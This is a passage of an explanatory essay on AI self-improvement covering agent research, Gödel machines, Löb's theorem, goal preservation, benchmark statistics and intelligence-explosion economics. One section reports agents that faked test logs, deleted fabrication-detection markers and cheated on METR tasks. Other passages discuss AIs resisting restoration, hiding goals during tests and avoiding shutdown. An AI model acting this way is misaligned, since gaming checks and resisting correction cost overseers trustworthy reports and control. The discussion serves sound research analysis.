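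Research requires more than programming, as Kirgis and colleagues found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' original authors, who judged the results, rejected both of the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

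Two projects are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer strictly. Both models are also already behind the best available. Even so, the result fits what AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine have in common, which is a score that showed whether the last change had helped. A researcher with an open question must instead decide which experiment to run, whether a surprising result is real and when the evidence is strong enough to stop.

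The Red Queen system did better at writing papers by its own standard. Its AI writers raised their acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the reviewers were also AI systems, so it is unclear whether human researchers would have accepted those papers.

### Knowing how a model behaves

None of these results required understanding the weights. AlphaEvolve used running times and autoresearch used an error score. The agents that rewrote their scaffolds needed to understand Python and learn from records of their own failures.

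A system can still learn something about itself from such records. In one run, a hyperagent working on paper review wrote in its notes that version 55 had been right 63% of the time but was too harsh, accepting only 25% of the papers. Version 64 was more balanced but slightly less accurate, and the hyperagent planned to combine the two. Version 66 then accepted 94% of the papers and was right only 52% of the time. The hyperagent concluded that a recent change had gone too far, and it rewrote the reviewer's instructions with clearer grounds for rejection.

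The hyperagent had learned how its language model responded to different instructions. It could use what it had learned without information about what happened inside the network when the instructions changed. But it had to learn by trial and error, and it could not predict that version 66 would accept nearly everything until it tested that version.

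## Testing whether a change is an improvement

An AI could try to prove mathematically that a change will help before making it, instead of running the changed version to find out. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program designed around this idea and named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

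### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One does whatever job the machine is for, such as steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings and the reward that each outcome brings. The machine's utility, u, is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. It then works as follows:

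1. The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to build a proof about it.
2. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof has this form: u(install the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).
3. If it does, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality covers every other rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine doesn't just take the first gain it finds. Suppose it has a million steps left and earns one point every 10 steps. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install would earn a point every 5 steps but delete the proof searcher. It would earn 199,800 points, about twice the 100,000 that the present code would earn. But if the machine would otherwise find, after 10,000 more steps, a rewrite that earns a point every 2 steps,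 waiting would earn about 496,000 points. Since waiting would earn more, the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense, as long as its axioms are consistent. But if the axioms describe the machine's surroundings wrongly, a rewrite it has proved optimal may not be optimal in practice.

Nobody has built a practical system that works like this. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, either because no proof exists or because it lacks the time and memory to find one. Finding proofs is slow because his initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If there are 64 instructions to choose from, a particular 20-instruction program gets one part in 64^20 of the time, or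 about one in 10^36. Even if that program needed only a single step, a computer running a billion billion steps a second would take roughly 40 billion years to reach it.

Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up the proof searcher because the searcher is part of the machine's own code. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that making one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast will save more time than the change takes to install. But the machine has to find that first proof with the slow searcher.

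The axioms are an even greater difficulty for a language model. To prove that more mathematics in the training data would make a model more useful, a developer would need axioms that implied it, including facts about the data and about what people will ask. Schmidhuber says that standard probability theory can handle such uncertainty, and that researchers already prove theorems about learning methods. But those theorems seldom show which of two training recipes will produce the better language model. He also lets the machine treat an observed result as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does, but for a training recipe that means running the experiment.

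Yampolskiy considers this kind of proof search infeasible in practice, and cites Nivel and Thórisson's view that a self-programming system has to proceed by experiment. Proof is still useful for narrow changes. For example, it can show that a faster routine always returns the same answers as the old one.

### Trusting a successor

Even an AI with unlimited time for proofs would have trouble approving its own replacement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies AIs that build successors very similar to themselves, which build similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. These AIs face an obstacle that comes from a result the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

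Let □P stand for "the system can prove P". One would expect a reliable system to be able to prove □P → P, meaning that if it can prove P, then P is true. Löb's theorem states that a system can prove this only for statements P that it can already prove. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the system can prove □P → P. Using the same trick as a quine, construct a sentence L that means "if the system can prove L, then P".
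2. If the system can prove L, it can also prove that it has done so. Combining the two gives it a proof of P. So □L → □P.
3. The system can follow step 2 itself. Together with □P → P, this gives it a proof of □L → P.
4. But □L → P is what L means, so the system has now proved L. By step 2, it can prove P.

If a system could prove the statement "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

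Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if it can prove that doing so is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that uses the same rule and the same logic. The old version can show that the new one will open a valve only if it has a proof that this is safe. To conclude that opening the valve will be safe, the old version has to trust that proof, but Löb's theorem prevents it from trusting proofs it hasn't seen. It could find a separate proof for every valve in every situation, but then it would have done all the new version's work in advance.

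The obstacle is odd because the new version is no less reliable than the old one. The AI could approve a successor with a weaker logic. Suppose its own logic consists of basic arithmetic plus 100 layers of trust, each adding the assumption that everything provable with the layers below is true. It can approve a successor with 99 layers, which can approve one with 98, and so on until the layers run out after 100 generations. Limits on memory and proof length don't remove the problem, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources.

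*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests getting around the obstacle by using the successor only as an assistant that proves theorems. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting the parts of its code it may rewrite. The problem gets much harder if the successor is also allowed to act.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem needs a sentence that refers to itself and three standard rules about provability. Under one of these rules, if a system can prove something, it can also prove that it can prove it. Common theories of knowledge and belief have similar rules. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these theories become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and presents two alternatives that avoid the obstacle.

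An AI could also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. In the simplest theorem, an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, and its utility depends only on its outward behavior. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the resulting behavior from the start.

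This agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so it doesn't really trust a successor. Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that makes its choices one at a time, but this creates a new problem. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, red is the better choice this time too, so it ends up with $5 instead of $10. To prove the theorem, Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent never gets stuck with a worse outcome in this way, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

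Like human programmers, an AI could accept a change that was very probably safe without proving that it was safe, but the risks add up over many changes. If each change has a 99.9% chance of causing no serious harm, the chance that 1,000 independent changes all cause none is about 37%.

### Changes to an AI's goals

A change might make an AI more capable but also alter what it tries to achieve. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to improve itself, because greater ability would help it achieve that goal. It would also have reason to protect its goal, because a later version with a different goal would do little to achieve the present one. The Gödel machine has this protection built in, since it can change its utility function only if the new function is provably better according to the old one.

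These two reasons can conflict, and Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks the reason for caution would often be stronger. People worry about AIs more capable than themselves because goals don't automatically improve with ability, it is hard to give an AI the intended goals, and an AI with almost any goal can benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Salib argues that a capable AI should worry about its own improved version for the same reasons. When he writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

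Even if the AI copies its goal into the new version, the new version may not do what the AI wants. Salib describes an AI whose training program rewards it for each paper clip it makes. If it copies this rule, the new version gets credit only for its own paper clips and has a reason to take the old version's steel. Both versions could instead share one score that counts all the clips, but training may have taught the AI to care about collecting steel rather than about the score, because collecting steel usually led to more paper clips. A cleverer version trained on the same score might discover that aluminum works better and stop collecting steel.

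To pass on its actual goals, the AI would have to find them in its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably. Salib concludes that what an AI does will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and controlling the goals of what it creates. He expects an AI of roughly human ability to recognize the danger before it can control those goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a while at about that point, at least if the AIs get to decide.

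How cautious an AI should be depends on what it could gain. Consider an AI that wants to discover medicines and expects to find one a year for ten years. An improved version would find ten a year, but would have only a 20% chance of keeping that goal. Improving now gives an expected 20 medicines, compared with 10 for staying the same, so the AI would go ahead despite an 80% risk of losing its goal. But if studying the problem for a year could raise the chance of keeping the goal to 90%, waiting would give about 82. Salib's argument is most convincing for an AI that has time to wait.

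Critics reply that many improvements would hardly threaten an AI's goals, such as faster chips, better tools, more reliable memory or narrow models trained for particular jobs. Salib agrees that some changes are safer, but he expects them to bring smaller gains and suspects that even a large increase in speed could alter an AI's priorities. Critics also suggest that an AI could make small changes, check each one and return to a backup if something went wrong. Salib answers that a version whose goals had changed would resist being restored, because that would undo its new goals. This answer is weaker if the old version stays in control and tests the new one as an isolated copy, though the copy might hide its goals until the test was over.

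Competition creates a different problem, because if 99 AIs hold back and one doesn't care what its successor wants, that one will build the successor. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people do, and in some theoretical results, programs cooperate reliably when they can read each other's code. But coordination would not restrain an AI that has no interest in cooperating, or the people who decide what to train.

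The debate also assumes that the AI has stable goals and tries to protect them. The coding agent in Karpathy's autoresearch changed training recipes because it was instructed to, and it had no step for checking whether the models it trained shared its goals. This shows that an AI can help build other models without first solving the problem Salib describes. The models were tiny, though, so the example is only weak evidence of how a much more capable AI would behave when designing its own replacement. A test that measures only ability won't detect a change of goals, so whoever runs the tests has to check for one separately.

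### How long one test takes

Zhang and colleagues observe that working systems have replaced proof with benchmarks and statistical estimates as the way to judge changes. How fast these systems can improve therefore depends partly on the edit-test cycle, the time and cost of making one change and learning whether it helped. A participant in *The first AI probably won’t be very smart* called this the "debugging cycle" and gave it as a reason why software should be easier to improve than people. The times in this table are rough, except for the autoresearch figure.

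| What someone changes | Time to get a result | Tests in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| A few letters of human DNA | Years, while a child grows up | Fewer than one |
| An ordinary program with automatic tests | 1 minute | About 500,000 |
| A scaffold, tested on a set of programming problems | 2 hours | About 4,400 |
| The recipe for a tiny model, as in autoresearch | 5 minutes | About 105,000 |
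| The recipe for one of the largest models | 2 months | 6 |

The comparison with DNA therefore favors an AI much more when it improves its scaffold than when it improves the recipe for a large model. A hundred experiments that each depend on the last take about eight hours at five minutes each, but almost 17 years at two months each. Running many experiments at once helps a researcher who already has a long list of ideas more than one who needs each result to think of the next experiment. Each experiment also uses computing power that the developer could have used for something else.

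Greater intelligence shortens the work before a test, such as coming up with an idea and writing the code, although a given training run takes the same time whoever designed it. A more intelligent AI could choose better experiments, stop hopeless runs early and make training faster, but it would still have to train a full-size model to test a training recipe at that scale.

### From small models to large ones

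Testing ideas on small models avoids slow training runs, but it works only if the ideas rank in the same order on large ones. For example, a new design might have a higher error than the old one on small models, but its error might fall by 12% with each tenfold increase in training computation, while the old design's falls by 10%. With enough computation, the new design would have the lower error.

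| Computation for training | Error, old design | Error, new design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The new design performs worse on the smallest models and clearly better on the largest. The reverse also happens, such as when a trick helps a small model learn something a large model would have learned anyway.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives evidence that this matters. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that further innovations added less than another factor of ten, which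 left most of the progress unexplained.

They then trained models of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew with the amount of computation. They extrapolated this trend to large models and could then account for a gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. The figure depends on the extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, experiments on small models would have greatly underestimated the most valuable change of the period.

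The same experiments also partly support small-scale testing, because many other innovations helped by about the same factor at every size. An AI could use small models to find such improvements, as Karpathy's agent did. To find something like the transformer, it would have to train models at several sizes and see how fast each design improved as size increased. That takes more compute, and the AI would still have to guess what happens beyond the largest size tested.

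### How many trials are enough

Even a fast test can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose the old version of an agent solves 50% of the problems it tries and the new one solves 51%. To detect the difference, a researcher runs each version on its own random sample of problems. She wants only a 5% chance of seeing a significant difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). The number of trials that each version needs is approximately

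n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. For rates of 0.50 and 0.51, n is about 39,000, but it falls to about 1,600 for rates of 0.50 and 0.55, because detecting a difference five times as large takes about one twenty-fifth as many trials.

SWE-bench Verified has only 500 problems. If two versions of an AI each tried a separate set of 500 problems, their success rates would have to differ by about 9 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 60 problems each, the number that most agents tried in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the difference would have to be about 26 points. At that system's cost of $350 for 60 problems, detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 51% with the same reliability would cost about $450,000. An AI that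 improved itself one percentage point at a time would usually be unable to tell which changes had worked.

The researcher can do much better by giving both versions the same problems. A problem that both solve, or that neither solves, says nothing about which is better, so only the rest matter. If d is the share of problems that exactly one version solves, the number of problems she needs is roughly

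n = 7.85 × d / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose 3% of the problems are solved only by the new version and 2% only by the old one. Then d is 0.05, and she needs about 3,900 problems for each version instead of 39,000. The saving depends on how consistent the agents are. A language model picks tokens partly at random, so even two runs of the same version may solve different problems. If every problem were a coin toss for both versions, d would be about 0.5 and pairing would save nothing.

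A finer-grained measure also helps. Autoresearch could detect small gains in five-minute runs because it averaged the model's error over a large amount of text instead of counting successes and failures.

Testing many changes creates another difficulty, because some useless ones will look good by luck. In 700 tests of useless edits at the 5% level, about 17 would appear to be significant improvements. This is why it matters that the 20 or so changes Karpathy's agent found also worked on a larger model. Similarly, if 80 agents each had a 50% chance of solving each problem in a 60-problem test, the best would typically score about 65%. The search would then seem to have gained 15 points when it had gained none. The remedy is to retest the winner on problems that weren't used to choose it, as Iacob and colleagues did with their scaffolds.

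### When the evaluator is wrong

More trials don't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. The easiest evaluator to use is the model itself. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) tested this by asking models to review their answers and correct any mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which a model working alone can't do.

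That result is now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2024, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model specifically to correct itself. Before this training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, a second attempt raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. Today's reasoning models often fix mistakes before they answer. But Kumar and colleagues' training still relied on outside checks, since it rewarded answers by comparing them with known solutions. After learning from many such checks, the model no longer needed one for each new problem.

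An agent can also corrupt its evaluator. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported that one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents claimed to have run tests on its code when it hadn't. It wrote a false log in which the tests passed, and later treated the log as real. The researchers then had the system try to reduce such fabrications. They scored agents with a program that detected fabrications using special markers in the record of each agent's tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers.

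The researchers caught this because they could read the edits. An unsupervised system would have kept that agent as its best, and the agent's descendants would have inherited the change. Developers can make such cheating harder by running the evaluator on a separate computer that the agent can't alter, but an agent may still find ways to pass the evaluation without doing the task.

Cheating also makes published measurements harder to interpret. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts where the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of a certain length, solves three honestly, passes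 three by cheating and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. The model's time horizon could be longer or shorter than these tasks, depending on the scoring rule.

Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of programming ability.

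These two flaws can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only a function with a particular name that the problem never mentions, a good programmer will probably fail it, while a model that has memorized the original solution will pass. An AI that used the benchmark to guide its self-improvement might then keep a change that improved its recall and discard one that improved its programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is less affected than a comparison between different models would be, because its first and last agents used the same language model and so had memorized the same solutions. But a new scaffold could still have helped the model recall them.

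### Exact checks and research judgment

Some tasks have evaluators that are hard to fool. A program can check exactly whether a list is in order, whether a chess game is won, or whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules. Checks on a program's speed and output, like AlphaEvolve's, are nearly as reliable, although a test on a sample of inputs can miss a rare error. AI systems can practice such tasks millions of times, and a higher score nearly always means they have improved at the task.

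General ability is harder to score because, as Yampolskiy points out, a change may improve a system in one area and make it worse in another. If a new version solves 5% more programming problems but makes 3% more mistakes on medical questions, whether it is better overall depends on how much each subject matters. He suggests measuring intelligence with something like an IQ test for machines. That would give the system a single score to improve, but somebody would still have to choose the questions, and the system might get better only at those.

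Research is harder still to evaluate, because the right answer isn't known in advance. The original authors judged whether the experiments answered the question and whether the conclusions followed when they rejected the papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents. Such judgments are slow and expensive, and experts often disagree. A program can imitate these judgments, but it may learn to reward papers that only look convincing. An idea's importance may become clear only years later, when others have built on it.

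Some parts of research can still be checked exactly. An AI with a theory about how a design behaves as models grow can predict the error of a model ten times larger, record the prediction, then train the model and compare. If it does this often, it will learn how far to trust its theories. But each prediction requires a training run, and the AI won't learn from the comparison which theories were worth testing.

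## Whether self-made improvements would compound

Each improvement can make an AI a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. If the gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty, AI capabilities grow at a rising rate even if nobody adds more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration. Otherwise, each improvement takes longer than the last.

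Compounding requires more than a speed-up. A tool that makes every researcher twice as fast doubles the pace of progress only once. For progress to keep accelerating, the faster research has to produce another tool that raises the pace again.

### Doublings and diminishing returns

Forethought expresses the balance between these two forces as a number, r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including the training recipe and the scaffold. If its quality doubles, the same chips can do roughly twice as much useful work.

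Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the research effort, because the chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. Each doubling of quality takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling, and dividing by 2 allows for the doubled research effort.

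For example, suppose a company has done 100 units of research. If r is 2, its total has to rise to 141 units for the first doubling and to 200 for the second. The second doubling takes 59 units of work instead of 41, but with twice the effort the company finishes it in 71% of the time the first took. If r is 0.5, the total has to rise to 400 units and then to 1,600. The second doubling takes four times as much work as the first and twice as long.

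| Doubling of quality | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| All four | 31 months | 4 years | 15 years |

If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so something must change before then. With r at 0.5, the AI still improves itself, but its quality rises by the same amount every year, so the improvements don't compound.

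Nobody can observe r directly. When software quality and research effort both grow steadily, though, r equals the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year, since both the staff of the leading companies and their chips for experiments have grown about that fast. They also collect estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Combining the two gives very different values of r:

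| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement | r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 times as long |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 15% longer |
| Initial training, another study | 3 times | 1 | The same time |
| All of development | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 8% less time |
| All of development, a newer estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 30% less time |

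Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1 in their calculation. Forethought concluded in 2025 that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. Both judgments are based on years when people did nearly all the research, and r may fall as researchers use up the best ideas.

### The time per generation

A new model can't help with research until somebody has designed, trained and tested it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". The formula ignores this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI could benefit from each idea immediately.

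He proves that when growth happens in such steps, capability can become infinite by some date only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total. The generation times must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, never add up to more than two years, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, eventually exceed any total. If the times shrink too slowly, larger gains can't make up for it, because only finitely many generations fit into the available time.

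Ord illustrates the point with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing all the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI systems would then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The third doubling would take six months, and so on, until computers became infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

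Now suppose the research for each new AI model speeds up in the same way, but every model also needs a three-month training run.

| Generation | Research time | Finished, if training took no time | Finished, with three-month runs | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | Month 24 | Month 27 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | Month 36 | Month 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | Month 42 | Month 51 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | Month 45 | Month 57 | 16 |
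| 5 | 6 weeks | Month 46.5 | Month 61.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | Just before month 48 | Month 78 | 1,024 |

If training runs took no time, capability would become infinite at month 48. Because of them, each generation takes at least three months, so capability always stays finite. Once research takes hardly any time, capability still doubles about four times a year, which is roughly a 16-fold increase each year.

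Training runs may also get shorter. Forethought points out that better algorithms have repeatedly cut the computation needed to train a given model, so developers could use such gains to finish training sooner. A tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce a three-month run to about nine days. But a company that uses the whole gain to shorten training doesn't get a better model.

A loop of self-improvement can take seconds when an agent rewrites its scaffold, or decades when it involves designing the next generation of chipmaking machines. Ord expects gains from rewriting the scaffold to run out soon if the model stays the same. More generally, he finds it plausible that generations of improvement will reach a minimum length while each one still raises capability by a fixed proportion. Growth might then accelerate while machines take over the work and shorten the generations, continue at a steady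 high rate once the generations can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

### Brains, economies and surroundings

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how strong this feedback would be on their shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that past progress is a poor guide because people made all of it with the same brains. If an AI could improve the part of itself that does the thinking, as in his example of the AI that rebuilds its own memory, he expected its progress to either die out quickly or accelerate sharply. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly.

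In Forethought's terms, he was saying that r is unlikely to be close to 1. But several of the estimates above are close to 1. With an r of 1.14, for instance, each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, so the pace would double after about eight doublings.

Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but humans can build rockets and chimpanzees can't. He concluded that modest changes to a mind's design can have enormous effects. This is a reason to expect large gains from some redesigns, but the changes that produced the human brain took millions of years of natural selection.

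Hanson argued from economic history. Growth has sped up sharply twice, when people took up farming and when they industrialized. The world economy's doubling time fell from hundreds of thousands of years to about a thousand, and then to about 15. Each time, the growth came from many innovations that spread through copying and trade, and no single village or firm left everyone else behind. Hanson expected AI to develop the same way. A capable mind depends on a large stock of specific knowledge and tools, most of which come from elsewhere, so a machine that improved only its own core would gain little over its rivals.

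Hanson thought that if AI brought another jump in growth as large as the earlier ones, the economy might double every few weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system could make such a jump alone.

The AI researcher François Chollet was more skeptical. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. People solve problems with a body, language, books, tools and other people, and most human ability has accumulated in civilization rather than in individual brains. He concluded that a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings.

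Chollet also argued that recursive improvement is already common and doesn't explode. Science produces instruments and methods that help scientists discover more, yet he judged its progress to be roughly linear even as the number of scientists grew exponentially. Later discoveries take more effort, and researchers find it harder to keep up with one another as a field grows.

Yudkowsky replied that surroundings can't explain the difference between people and chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't become an engineer. He also objected to the comparison with science, because science has never improved scientists' brains. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish how strong the feedback would be if the researchers themselves improved.

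Ord explains that whether progress looks linear can also depend on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But every 400 points on that scale multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. AI software has also become exponentially more efficient, while the research effort behind it grew exponentially. This looks more like an r near 1 than the stagnation Chollet described.

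### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Chollet's point about surroundings applies most directly to the chips on which AI companies test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only about 10% for final training runs. If AI gave a company a million new researchers but no new chips, they would all have to share the existing chips to run their experiments.

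How much they could achieve depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more researchers can go on raising the pace without more experiments. When it is below 1, the pace has a ceiling. In this example, researchers and experiments matter equally at the start, and only the number of researchers grows:

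| Number of researchers | Pace if σ = 2 | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as many | 30 times | 10 times | Almost 2 times |
| 1 million times as many | 250,000 times | 1,000 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave a value of about 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion without more chips. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI models, the estimate was close to zero, at which extra researchers would be almost useless. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

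The two models rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments are enough. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If researchers can learn what they need from models of that size, they can now run 700 times as many experiments on the same chips. If each experiment instead has to use a fixed share of the largest model's computation, such as a hundredth, the number of experiments rises only if the company gets more chips.

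Some algorithms may also need a great deal of computation before they become useful, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until the company trains with more computation. In such a world, an army of brilliant researchers could discover methods that nobody had the chips to use.

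AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's research agents to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. It empties those branches quickly, and the rest of the harvest depends on people or a better robot.

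The supply of chips can grow, however. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. More capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This creates a second feedback loop through the economy, which is slower than the software loop because it needs factories, power stations and building permits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. This loop looks more like the world Hanson described than like one machine rewriting itself.

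### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations into a single test. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. From past models, they estimate that algorithms must become about 2.7 times as efficient to add 6.5 points. With r at 1, the test requires each extra point to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the test if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

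Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point, which falls short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate was probably too high. They conclude that the feedback couldn't yet sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger. In a METR note from July 2026, two of them call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

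The writer Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In his September 2026 guest post *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The economist Noah Smith, who published the post, summarizes its reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability added less speed than the one before, and further progress would need exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

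Anthropic also reported that month that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The share of work Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

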